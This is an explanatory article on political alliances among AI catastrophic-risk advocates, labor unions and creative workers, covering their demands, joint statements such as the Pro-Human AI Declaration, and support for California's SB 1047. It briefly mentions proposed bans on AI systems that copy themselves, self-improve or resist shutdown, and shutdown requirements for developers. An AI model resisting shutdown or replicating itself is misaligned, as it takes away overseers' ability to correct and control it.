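# Alliances between AI safety advocates, labor unions and creative workers

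## The three groups and what each wants from AI policy

Since 2023, three groups outside the AI industry have pressed lawmakers, mostly in the United States, to limit artificial intelligence. Catastrophic-risk advocates campaign for rules to prevent AI disasters on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Labor unions want a say in how employers use AI and in what happens to the workers it replaces. Creators, meaning actors, musicians, writers, visual artists and others who earn a living from creative work, object to AI companies copying their work, voices and faces. Some people in all three groups have signed the same letters and supported the same bills, and some would like a standing alliance.

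How far such an alliance could go depends on what each group is asking for, and from whom. The groups overlap, since the main American actors' union is also a body of creative workers, and members of each group disagree among themselves. But the groups have different sources of funding, their leaders answer to different people, and most of their demands apply to different parts of the AI business.

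### Catastrophic-risk advocates

AI safety advocates mainly fear that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The advocates worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, because nobody has shown how to control such a system. Many also worry that someone will use a less advanced model to make a biological weapon.

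Their demands vary a good deal in strength. ControlAI, which lobbies in Britain, Canada and the United States, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an appeal to donors, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that ControlAI would have a roughly 10 percent chance of winning a ban with that budget. They also explain that ControlAI deliberately campaigns only on the risk from superintelligence. They argue that a public that only vaguely dislikes AI will settle for weak policies that don't stop the race to superintelligence.

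Other advocates settle for frontier safety rules, at least for now. These rules apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, which a few companies build at very high cost. The rules can require a developer to test its models, publish a safety plan, accept outside audits or report incidents.

Much of the money behind this work comes from a few large donors. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). It then gave about $1.9 million more, which its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) describes as roughly a year of parting support. Coefficient Giving is still the largest donor in the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors, reports that it gave $400 million to AI safety of all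 kinds in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. According to its *Finances* page, it raised little that year and covered the shortfall from an endowment funded by a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency programmer. It takes no money from AI companies, and a five-person board keeps its positions in line with its mission.

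### Unions

Union leaders answer to many more people. The AFL-CIO, the biggest American union federation, represents nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Members' dues fund its 65 affiliated unions, which include the American Federation of Teachers, and the unions fund the federation. Leaders of the affiliated unions met in Minneapolis in June 2026 to set the federation's agenda, and North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* goes through it item by item.

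Unions mainly fear that workers will lose their jobs or keep them on worse terms. "We feel afraid that technology is going to make us earn less," AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said in a speech that Bloomberg Law covered in *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023). Public employees see this threat even from AI that isn't very capable. In the resolution *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), delegates of AFSCME, the main union of state and local government workers, complained that officials use the mere availability of AI tools as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

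Unions mainly want employers to negotiate with them before introducing AI. The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to its AI principles adds demands for advance notice of job cuts, income support and retraining, and human review of any automated decision about pay, discipline or firing. It also describes surveillance systems that can alert managers when somebody says the word "union." These concerns are about present harms, meaning damage from AI already in use, such as lost work, copied art, cloned voices and employee monitoring.

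Unions are divided, though. The building trades unions, which represent electricians, plumbers and other construction workers, earn a great deal from data center construction, and *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes them as leading the fight against moratoriums on it. Shawn Fain, president of the auto workers' union, has attacked the industry's billionaires while asking for workers' "fair share" of the profits and a 32-hour week, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. These demands concern who gains from AI, and a rich, highly automated economy could in principle meet them. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation, has moved closest to the catastrophic-risk advocates. In September 2026 she said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" (VitalLaw,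 *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*).

### Creators

Creators had begun to organize around AI by early 2023, and it became a dispute with employers that summer, when Hollywood screenwriters and actors were on strike at the same time. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the actors struck partly because studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose. The studios disputed this account. In November 2023 the actors settled for a contract with terms on consent and pay for digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. They ratified it with 78 percent in favor.

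The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, answers to the performers who vote on its contracts. Writers have the Authors Guild, a nonprofit association that told the White House it had more than 17,000 members (Authors Guild, 2025). Both work with companies when their interests align. In March 2023, SAG-AFTRA co-founded the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes the record labels' trade body. Similar bodies in Britain, including the Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators, warned in a report of serious risk to their members' jobs, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*.

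Creators fear that AI systems built from their work will undersell them. They mostly demand that AI companies get their permission and pay them. The Authors Guild proposes a collective license, under which one organization would negotiate fees with AI companies for every author who opts in and distribute the money. It also wants annual payments for members' books that are already in models and can't now be removed, for as long as those models stay in use. SAG-AFTRA has signed agreements with the voice-AI companies Replica Studios, Narrativ and Ethovox, according to the timeline on its website.

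None of this requires AI to stop or even slow down. In fact, the Human Artistry Campaign argued in an announcement printed in Allegro's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026) that unlicensed copying threatens "America's AI superiority" because models will run short of good human material to learn from. A catastrophic-risk advocate who wants the AI race to end would be unlikely to make that argument.

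Some creators do want a slowdown. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, which began in the autumn of 2026, brings together YouTube presenters, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, who have more than 300 million subscribers combined. Their single demand is to "slow down AI" through international agreements and controls on the specialized chips that frontier AI needs. Their concerns range from artists having to compete with copies of themselves to human extinction. But these presenters own their channels and sell directly to an audience, so they are in a rather different position from a background actor or a midlist novelist.

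### What a law can regulate

Much of the confusion about whether the three groups agree comes from the phrase "AI regulation," which covers at least four things. A law can govern how a model is built, what data it is trained on, how AI is used to imitate people, or how it is used at work.

Laws on building a model apply to the developer, before or shortly after release. Encode, a small advocacy group that takes money from foundations, including the Future of Life Institute, helped pass three such laws. In California, frontier developers must disclose their safety measures and may not punish employees who blow the whistle. In New York, they must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In Illinois, they must let third parties audit their safety practices. The New York law resembles SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, as Drew noted in *Two State AI Laws to Watch* while the New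 York bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

Lawmakers can also hold developers responsible after harm occurs, through developer liability, a legal duty on the maker of an AI model to pay for harm the model causes. Without such a duty, if a company's AI agent deletes customers' records, the customers may have a claim only against that company and not against the firm that trained the agent. Both kinds of law are harder to apply to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. Its maker cannot recall it and may not know who is using it or for what.

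Training data is mainly a matter of copyright. The Authors Guild wants developers to get consent before using works and to disclose which ones they use. In September 2023, it joined 17 authors in suing OpenAI for infringement. Laws on imitation can forbid a particular output without restricting the model or its training data. Under a 2024 California law, for instance, a studio cannot enforce a contract clause that lets it replace a performer with a digital replica unless the clause describes the intended uses and the performer was represented by a lawyer or a union. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness.

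Rules on the use of AI at work bind the employer, who has usually bought the system from somebody else. These rules can come from a statute or a union contract.

| What the rule governs | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Unions | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model | Main demand | Partial support: the AFL-CIO wants testing, and liability for harm | Outside the main demands, except for Team Human |
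| Training data | Not a priority | The AFL-CIO backs consent and pay | Main demand of writers and musicians |
| Imitation of a person | Some work: Encode helped pass a federal ban on deepfake pornography | The AFL-CIO backs the NO FAKES Act | Main demand of actors |
| Use of AI at work | Some support through joint letters | Main demand | Mostly through union contracts |

Of the three groups, unions have the most demands, partly because creators' unions belong to the AFL-CIO and bring their own. At the Minneapolis convention, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' chief negotiator, told delegates from every trade that if someone can copy your voice or harvest your data, "this is about you" (SAG-AFTRA News, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’*).

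Even so, a law can satisfy one group without helping another. An AI company could license every book, pay every actor and still build a superintelligence that nobody can control. A model that passes every safety test could still replace call center workers, perhaps sooner, because employers would trust it more.

Another dispute is over whether states can write their own AI laws. Federal preemption, in which a federal law blocks states from passing or enforcing their own laws on a subject, would undo much of what all three groups have won, because Congress has passed little on AI. Encode still runs the coalition it built to defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the spring of 2026, some 40 organizations asked Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling," meaning a minimum that states may exceed. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations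 call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors, Encode and the Future of Life Institute among the signatories.

### Three depths of alliance

That letter is the weakest kind of alliance, in which groups only sign the same text. Signing takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the organizers had already sent the letter, and the chief executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 went on building larger models. Signatures do show what a group is willing to say in public and with whom. For example, the teachers' federation and SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and Pause AI.

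Backing the same bill takes more, because an organization has to use lobbyists' time and political favors and accept particular wording. It can still do this with partners it doesn't like. SAG-AFTRA drafted the NO FAKES Act with the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the big studios. Senators published the draft in October 2023, while the actors were still on strike against those studios. By summer 2024, OpenAI supported the bill too.

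In the deepest kind of alliance, groups share an organization, money or strategy, and each gives up some control over what it says and when. Team Human comes close, since the presenters supply the audience and the Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded, is a standing body of more than 50 organizations that coordinates policy work and tests campaign messages. Its five steering organizations are the institute, the Canadian research center Mila, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, none of which is a union or a creators' body.

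Some unions do have ties this close with AI companies. The teachers' federation trains educators in a program it set up with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in March 2026 the national coalition of building trades announced a training partnership with OpenAI.

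## Actors, musicians, writers and unions as signatories of AI risk statements

The alliance began largely with jointly signed public statements. Since 2023, catastrophic-risk advocates have organized three prominent statements on AI. One well-known musician signed the first, several famous actors and musicians signed the second, and the signatories of the third included two national unions. The statements also came to address work, which the first doesn't mention and the third raises in its second sentence.

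### The extinction statement, May 2023

People who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The one-sentence statement proposes no law, deadline or institution. In a short introduction, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to publicize how many experts took those risks seriously.

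The *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) was aimed at experts, and most of its signatories were experts. A day after its release, the list of signatories had two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures." The only musician in either was Grimes, the Canadian singer and producer, and no union or creators' organization appeared.

Grimes was also an odd representative of creators. Uproxx pointed out that she had spent the previous few months encouraging people to make AI music with her voice and had started a platform for it. Most performers who objected to AI at the time were trying to stop this kind of use.

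Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike for four weeks when the Center for AI Safety released the statement. AI was among the disputed issues, but the announcement did not link the statement to the strike. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did acknowledge more immediate risks, such as malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment.

Performers, meanwhile, were using the word "existential" to describe a threat to their profession. A union can bargain over such a threat, though it can hardly bargain over human extinction. In a statement thanking Senator Chuck Schumer's working group on AI, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA called AI tools "an existential threat to our livelihood and art" and, in the same sentence, an opportunity to "augment and amplify what we do."

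### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

Creators became more visible in 2024, when a group of actors and other artists wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1047. In October 2025, famous entertainers signed a much stronger demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Its introduction lists the concerns behind it, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ending with extinction.

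The entertainers who signed the Statement on Superintelligence all did so as individuals. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* adds the singer Kate Bush, the film director Daniel Kwan and, again, Grimes. The institute's announcement doesn't mention a union, although its campaign kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, included a template for organizations that wanted to add their logo. The executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, signed the earlier statement in 2023, but Euronews (2025) reported that neither was on the new list.

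Fry signed because of catastrophic risk. He called superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal" and said that it would give us a power we could neither understand nor control. Gordon-Levitt instead objected to the companies' pursuit of profit. In a video that TheWrap transcribed, he asked why companies couldn't just build one tool to cure diseases and another for national security. He answered that they want to make money from a product that imitates a person, befriends or seduces users, and will "turn us all into slop junkies," and said that this is what they mean by superintelligence.

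The institute uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms every human at nearly everything. Such a system would be dangerous even if it never served an advertisement, and a company could build an addictive chatbot that is nowhere near superintelligent. Gordon-Levitt stated the two conditions accurately and urged people to sign, so he gave the statement the support it needed. But his signature is mainly evidence of anger about present harms, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a considered view on whether anyone can control superintelligence.

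Some critics thought the statement missed those harms. According to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*, the technology site Futurism objected that AI doesn't have to reach superintelligence to cause chaos. The statement's organizers were more interested in how far the concern had spread. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, said earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds." Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, told TIME that only a "widespread realization among society at all its levels" was likely to stop the companies. If he is right, a statement signed only by experts is unlikely to stop them.

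### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

The institute recruited organizations for its next text, which was much longer. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Tegmark had invited them after a trial run in Manhattan, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. The group included union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics, progressive organizers and pro-Trump media figures. The list of attendees is still private.

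No one from the AI industry attended the meeting. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the Future of Life Institute's program on the future, called this "a very deliberate design choice," because she had seen companies dominate such meetings through their size and money. This was a big change for the institute, which had drawn up principles for AI research at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, with more than 100 technology figures present. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed the principles.

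Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation couldn't get to New Orleans, but she helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union had talked to Tegmark at length over several months. She had found that the institute's outlook closely matched her union's guidelines for classroom use of AI, and said the two organizations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while" without realizing it. NBC News, in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, also names the federation among the drafters, together with the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Attendees then voted on the principles, and the least popular one won 94 percent approval.

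The institute published the result on March 4, 2026. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, puts the number of principles at 33, under five headings. (News reports sometimes give 34.)

Three labor organizations are on the published list: the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO itself is not on the list, although the Future of Life Institute at first told reporters that it was. Nguyen had to correct her article, which explains that the Tech Institute is a separate entity. Her article also mentions a "Screen Writers Guild," but the list includes no writers' union. The Authors Guild, the musicians' union and the building trades are also absent. The only small creators' body on the list is the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association.

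Many creators signed as individuals, including Gordon-Levitt again, the actors Frances Fisher and Alyson Stoner, and the filmmaker Marshall Herskovitz. About a dozen people gave SAG-AFTRA as their affiliation, including the union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and six members of its national or Los Angeles boards, so support inside the union extended beyond whoever approved the official signature.

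Anyone can endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on its website, so the total number of signatories is less informative than the few dozen names near the top, which give the list whatever political weight it has. The list has grown to roughly 300 organizations and 900 people, some of them entered twice, and includes a travel site, a river club and a seventh grader.

### The "race to replace"

The preamble describes the concern that unites this coalition, a "race to replace" in which AI replaces humans as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles," while power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines."

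The sentence presents an actor's fear of losing work and a computer scientist's fear of losing control as stages of the same process. Tegmark made the connection more briefly in AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), saying that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job." SAG-AFTRA needed little persuading to adopt this language. In 2025 it responded to Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character promoted as an actor, by declaring itself "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*.

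"Replace" covers two rather different events, though. When a studio uses a synthetic performer, a union can fight the producer who made that decision. When AI takes over "decision-making roles," there may eventually be no producer left to fight. People who worry about only one of these events can sign the preamble in good conscience, which is useful for a coalition, but their signatures don't show which one they had in mind.

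### What the principles offer each group

Every group got something from the 33 principles, but the catastrophic-risk advocates got the most specific wording.

| Group | Principles that help most | Demands the principles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Shared Prosperity; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; No Liability Shield | Collective bargaining, notice of job cuts, retraining, limits on surveillance at work |
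| Creators | Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; Data Rights and Privacy | Copyright, payment for training data, control over digital replicas |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight | An international treaty, controls on chips |

The principle on superintelligence repeats the October 2025 statement almost word for word, including both conditions. Legislators could draft bills from other principles, which would forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown, and would expose executives to criminal penalties for catastrophic harm.

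The two labor principles are much looser, and an employer who had just automated a call center could probably sign both. Under Shared Prosperity, the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly," but no mechanism is specified. Decisions about AI's role in "transforming work" require democratic support, which could mean a union vote, an act of Congress or very little.

Creators come first in the preamble's list of people whom AI might replace, but little in the statement is written specifically for them. Labels on AI-generated content would help human artists stand out. The right to delete personal data from training sets might cover an actor's voice or face, depending on how lawmakers define personal data. That right would be hard to extend to a novel or a song, which may be one reason writers' organizations are not among the signatories, though none has said so.

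Much of the text concerns children, with principles against emotional manipulation and addictive design and in favor of safety tests on chatbots. The teachers' federation had more to gain from these principles than from the rest of the text. The reasons Weingarten gave for signing were about schools and child safety, so her union signed partly as an expert on children and only partly as a representative of workers who could lose their jobs.

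### What a signature commits a union to

A signature formally commits a union to very little. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as first issued, states above its principles that the signatories "agree with the spirit" of what follows. They don't have to lobby, pay, consult members or turn down money from AI companies. They could also attach reservations, as the Project Liberty Institute did when it noted that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration." SAG-AFTRA has therefore endorsed a list that includes a ban on superintelligence, but its signature doesn't mean it is campaigning for one.

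About three weeks after the declaration came out, SAG-AFTRA announced that it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's policy framework for AI, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union praised the White House for recognizing that American leadership in AI must go "hand in hand with strong protections for human creativity." Aguirre had just told Nguyen that the same government was backing the AI companies and wanted "to keep them unrestrained." None of the declaration's 33 principles prevented SAG-AFTRA from taking a different view, and it backed the framework because its members could get protection for their voices and faces.

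An organization's signature means more than an individual's. Joseph Gordon-Levitt can sign whatever he likes, but a union's officers have to answer to members who may ask why their union is worrying about superintelligence, and they must expect employers, politicians and journalists to quote the statement back to them. When they sign anyway, they are judging that most members will agree or at least won't mind. Before October 2025, no American union of this size had endorsed a demand to prohibit superintelligence in one of these statements, and by March 2026 two had.

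The teachers' federation made the firmest commitment of the three, because it helped write the text and its president also signed in her own name. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's signature is harder to interpret. It suggests that people close to the AFL-CIO were sympathetic, but it doesn't bind the AFL-CIO or any of its affiliated unions.

The three decisions to sign were also connected. All three organizations took part in the fourth Labor Innovation & Technology Summit, which SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO hosted to coincide with a large electronics trade show. Union leaders there called for a "pro-jobs approach" to new technology at work. The Future of Life Institute probably reached a group of unions that already knew each other and were already interested in AI, so their signatures are weaker evidence about the rest of the labor movement than three independent decisions would be.

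### What the signatures achieved

The three statements have drawn attention and led to some working relationships, but none has produced a ban on superintelligence or anything close to one. The 2025 statement had about 1,500 signatures when Gordon-Levitt announced his. It had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. By comparison, the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training drew more than 30,000, according to AFP. Signing online takes almost no effort, however, and there is no way to tell how many people signed because Prince Harry or Kate Bush had.

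The 2025 statement sets two conditions, safety and public buy-in. Stephen Fry's signature adds nothing to those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on safety, because a famous actor knows no more than anyone else about controlling AI. On public buy-in, an actor has one vote like everyone else and is as qualified as a computer scientist. Actors do have expertise in what happens when somebody copies their face or voice, but the statement doesn't address this.

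Unions bring votes to the alliance. Weingarten told Nguyen that her federation could perhaps have pressed lawmakers on child safety by itself, but that its pressure would have been limited, whereas a group of unions, churches and some political opponents would make the same lawmakers nervous. "And you start with a statement of principles," she said. This is a sensible account of the declaration's purpose, but it also means that the value of the signatures depends on what the unions do next. The AFL-CIO itself and the Future of Life Institute both signed that spring's letter to Congress, which the Economic Policy Institute published. But that letter was about workers and state laws, so it is weak evidence that unions will put effort into the issue of superintelligence.

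Turning any of this into election results is harder still. The Future of Life Institute put up to $8 million into an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its own polling found large majorities for the declaration's principles. But as a charity, it cannot legally endorse candidates or campaign for them. Unions can do both through their political funds, and they have members in every state who are used to canvassing. They would have to decide that superintelligence was worth some of the effort they could otherwise spend on wages, health care and the right to organize.

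## Joint letters, testimony and support for frontier safety bills

Unions and creators had also testified and lobbied on AI alongside catastrophic-risk advocates well before the New Orleans meeting. Their biggest joint effort was for SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

### The Senate forums of 2023

On September 13, 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought 22 executives, researchers and campaigners to a closed meeting with about two-thirds of the Senate. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West. When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, everyone raised a hand, according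 to a Washington Post story reprinted by the Press Herald. They talked for six hours but reached little agreement on how the government should intervene.

Shuler later recounted telling the executives to bring workers in while the companies were still researching and developing the technology, and to retrain anyone whose job changed (*AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, 2023). Before the meeting, she had said that workers were tired of being "guinea pigs in an AI live experiment" (Michigan Public, *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate*, 2023).

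On the 135th day of the screenwriters' strike, Stiehm asked senators to base any AI policy on consent, compensation and the protection of human jobs. In her full remarks, which appear in WGA's *IATSE Appreciation, a Power Trip, and Talking AI in DC* (2023), she also explained why the union appealed to Congress during a contract fight. Screenwriters could bargain with studios every three years, she said, but most artists have no such union, and bargaining couldn't solve all of the screenwriters' problems either.

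The technology critics in the room disagreed with one another. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, wanted restraints on the race between AI companies, which he said would otherwise "end in tragedy." Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy' if Washington* reported that he answered yes when asked whether AI threatens humanity. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies errors and bias in AI systems, told the Post that she had tried to move the discussion away from AI that works too well to control and toward systems that already fail people.

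Among the executives, Musk could imagine a dedicated regulator, and Altman thought someone should evaluate models before deciding which ones companies could release openly. In remarks his company circulated beforehand, IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed any licensing of AI because it would favor large incumbents.

A company could have met all of Shuler's and Stiehm's requests without addressing the race Harris described. Shuler's request was still unusual for a union because it covered AI laboratories as well as workplaces.

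Schumer's eight later forums mostly separated these subjects again. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended each one. Five unions attended the workforce forum. SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland attended the copyright forum and argued for the NO FAKES Act. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents janitors, home care workers and public employees, wrote to the senators about electronic monitoring and automated management, which it called "already pervasive" (SEIU, 2023).

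Amanda Ballantyne, who directed the AFL-CIO's technology institute, attended the same forum as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in October 2023. Miller also lists her at the December forum on "doomsday scenarios", with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about uncontrollable AI for longer than almost anyone. Schumer opened that session by asking each guest for their probability of doom. More than two years later, Ballantyne's institute signed Tegmark's declaration. Attending a forum together is weak evidence of cooperation, but it means the two organizations had already had some contact by 2026.

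The forums produced no common proposal. In 2024, the two screenwriters' guilds and two media unions wrote to Schumer again, asking that any AI law protect journalists and creative workers, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Unions Call on Congress to Ensure Journalists, Creative Workers Are Protected*.

### What SB 1047 would have done

According to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Their developers would have had to adopt safeguards, largely of their own choosing, against disasters such as a severe cyberattack or an engineered pandemic. They would also have had to share their safety plans with California's attorney general, keep the ability to shut their models down, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The attorney general could have sued them over harm their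 models caused.

The bill did not address jobs, copyright or digital replicas. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and the debate in the legislature was mostly between advocates concerned about catastrophic risk and the technology industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against it. So did leading Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed." After amendments it had requested, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

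SB 1047 eventually drew support from many unions. The sponsors' press release, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, lists SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the food and commercial workers, the Iron Workers and California's statewide labor federation, as well as more than 180 artists. The building trades, which include the Iron Workers, have resisted limits on data center construction, but SB 1047 did not restrict construction.

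This list is the campaign's own and doesn't show how much work each union did. SAG-AFTRA's part is much better documented. According to Variety, the actors' union took no part while the bill was in the legislature. It wrote to Newsom on September 9, when the bill needed only his signature, and the other Hollywood unions were not involved at all.

### Why a performers' union backed it

SAG-AFTRA's letter called SB 1047 "a measured first step" and described it as a safeguard against AI-enabled disasters, such as attacks on infrastructure or the development of bioweapons. The union said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because people had used AI to make fake pornography of its members and to steal their likenesses. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) first reported the letter.

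That is a rather weak argument for this particular bill. A model that costs a tiny fraction of $100 million can produce a pornographic deepfake, and SB 1047 would not have covered such a model. But the union's experience explains why its officers believed that AI companies wouldn't restrain themselves, and that belief does support a safety law, whatever harm the law covers.

Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, agreed in Variety that the union's interest came from having "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI." He also gave a better reason for supporting the bill, which was that it applied only to "incredibly powerful expensive systems" that could cause mass harm. "Why not regulate at that level?" he asked. A union lawyer who wanted to use the bill as leverage over studios would probably not have praised it for exempting almost everyone.

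Bennett's members went further on September 24, when more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published an open letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signatories. They thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas a week earlier and told him that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone."

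They also reminded Newsom that they had voted for him. Some had supported him in other ways too. J.J. Abrams had donated $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Hamill and Rhimes had backed him when opponents tried to recall him in 2021. Helping to keep him in office gave these supporters a source of influence beyond the expertise an AI researcher can offer.

The union's president, Fran Drescher, signed the letter, as did Crabtree-Ireland and 12 members of the national board. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* calls this the first organized celebrity campaign for AI rules beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests. The union was then tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Sean Astin, a board member, sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own. He became the union's president a year later and held that post when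 it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The bill's sponsors may have heavily influenced some of the online creators' posts. Their campaign page for creators, *Help spread the word!*, asked for short videos and offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback. The sponsors seem to have been less involved in the open letter. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote it and that many of them had read the whole bill. That person was anonymous and sympathetic to the campaign, but Astin's letter at least suggests that some signatories knew what they were supporting.

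Signers didn't have to share the sponsors' worries. The comedian Adam Conover said in his video for the bill that "a lot of what you hear about the robot uprising is fluff." He supported it anyway because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, came closer to the advocates' view when he compared Geoffrey Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer.

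By September 9, when the union's letter was sent, the legislature had already passed the two replica bills, which SAG-AFTRA described as "a legislative priority," so the union no longer needed to lobby legislators for them. But Newsom hadn't signed them yet, so the union was asking him for a favor on someone else's bill while he could still veto the two it had prioritized.

### Four bills and one veto

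Newsom signed the two digital replica bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters. AB 2602 covers the use of replicas in performers' contracts, and AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone makes a replica of a dead performer. According to SAG-AFTRA, Drescher said at the signing that AI threatened "workers in all fields" and that no technology should enter society without careful thought about its long-term effects on humanity.

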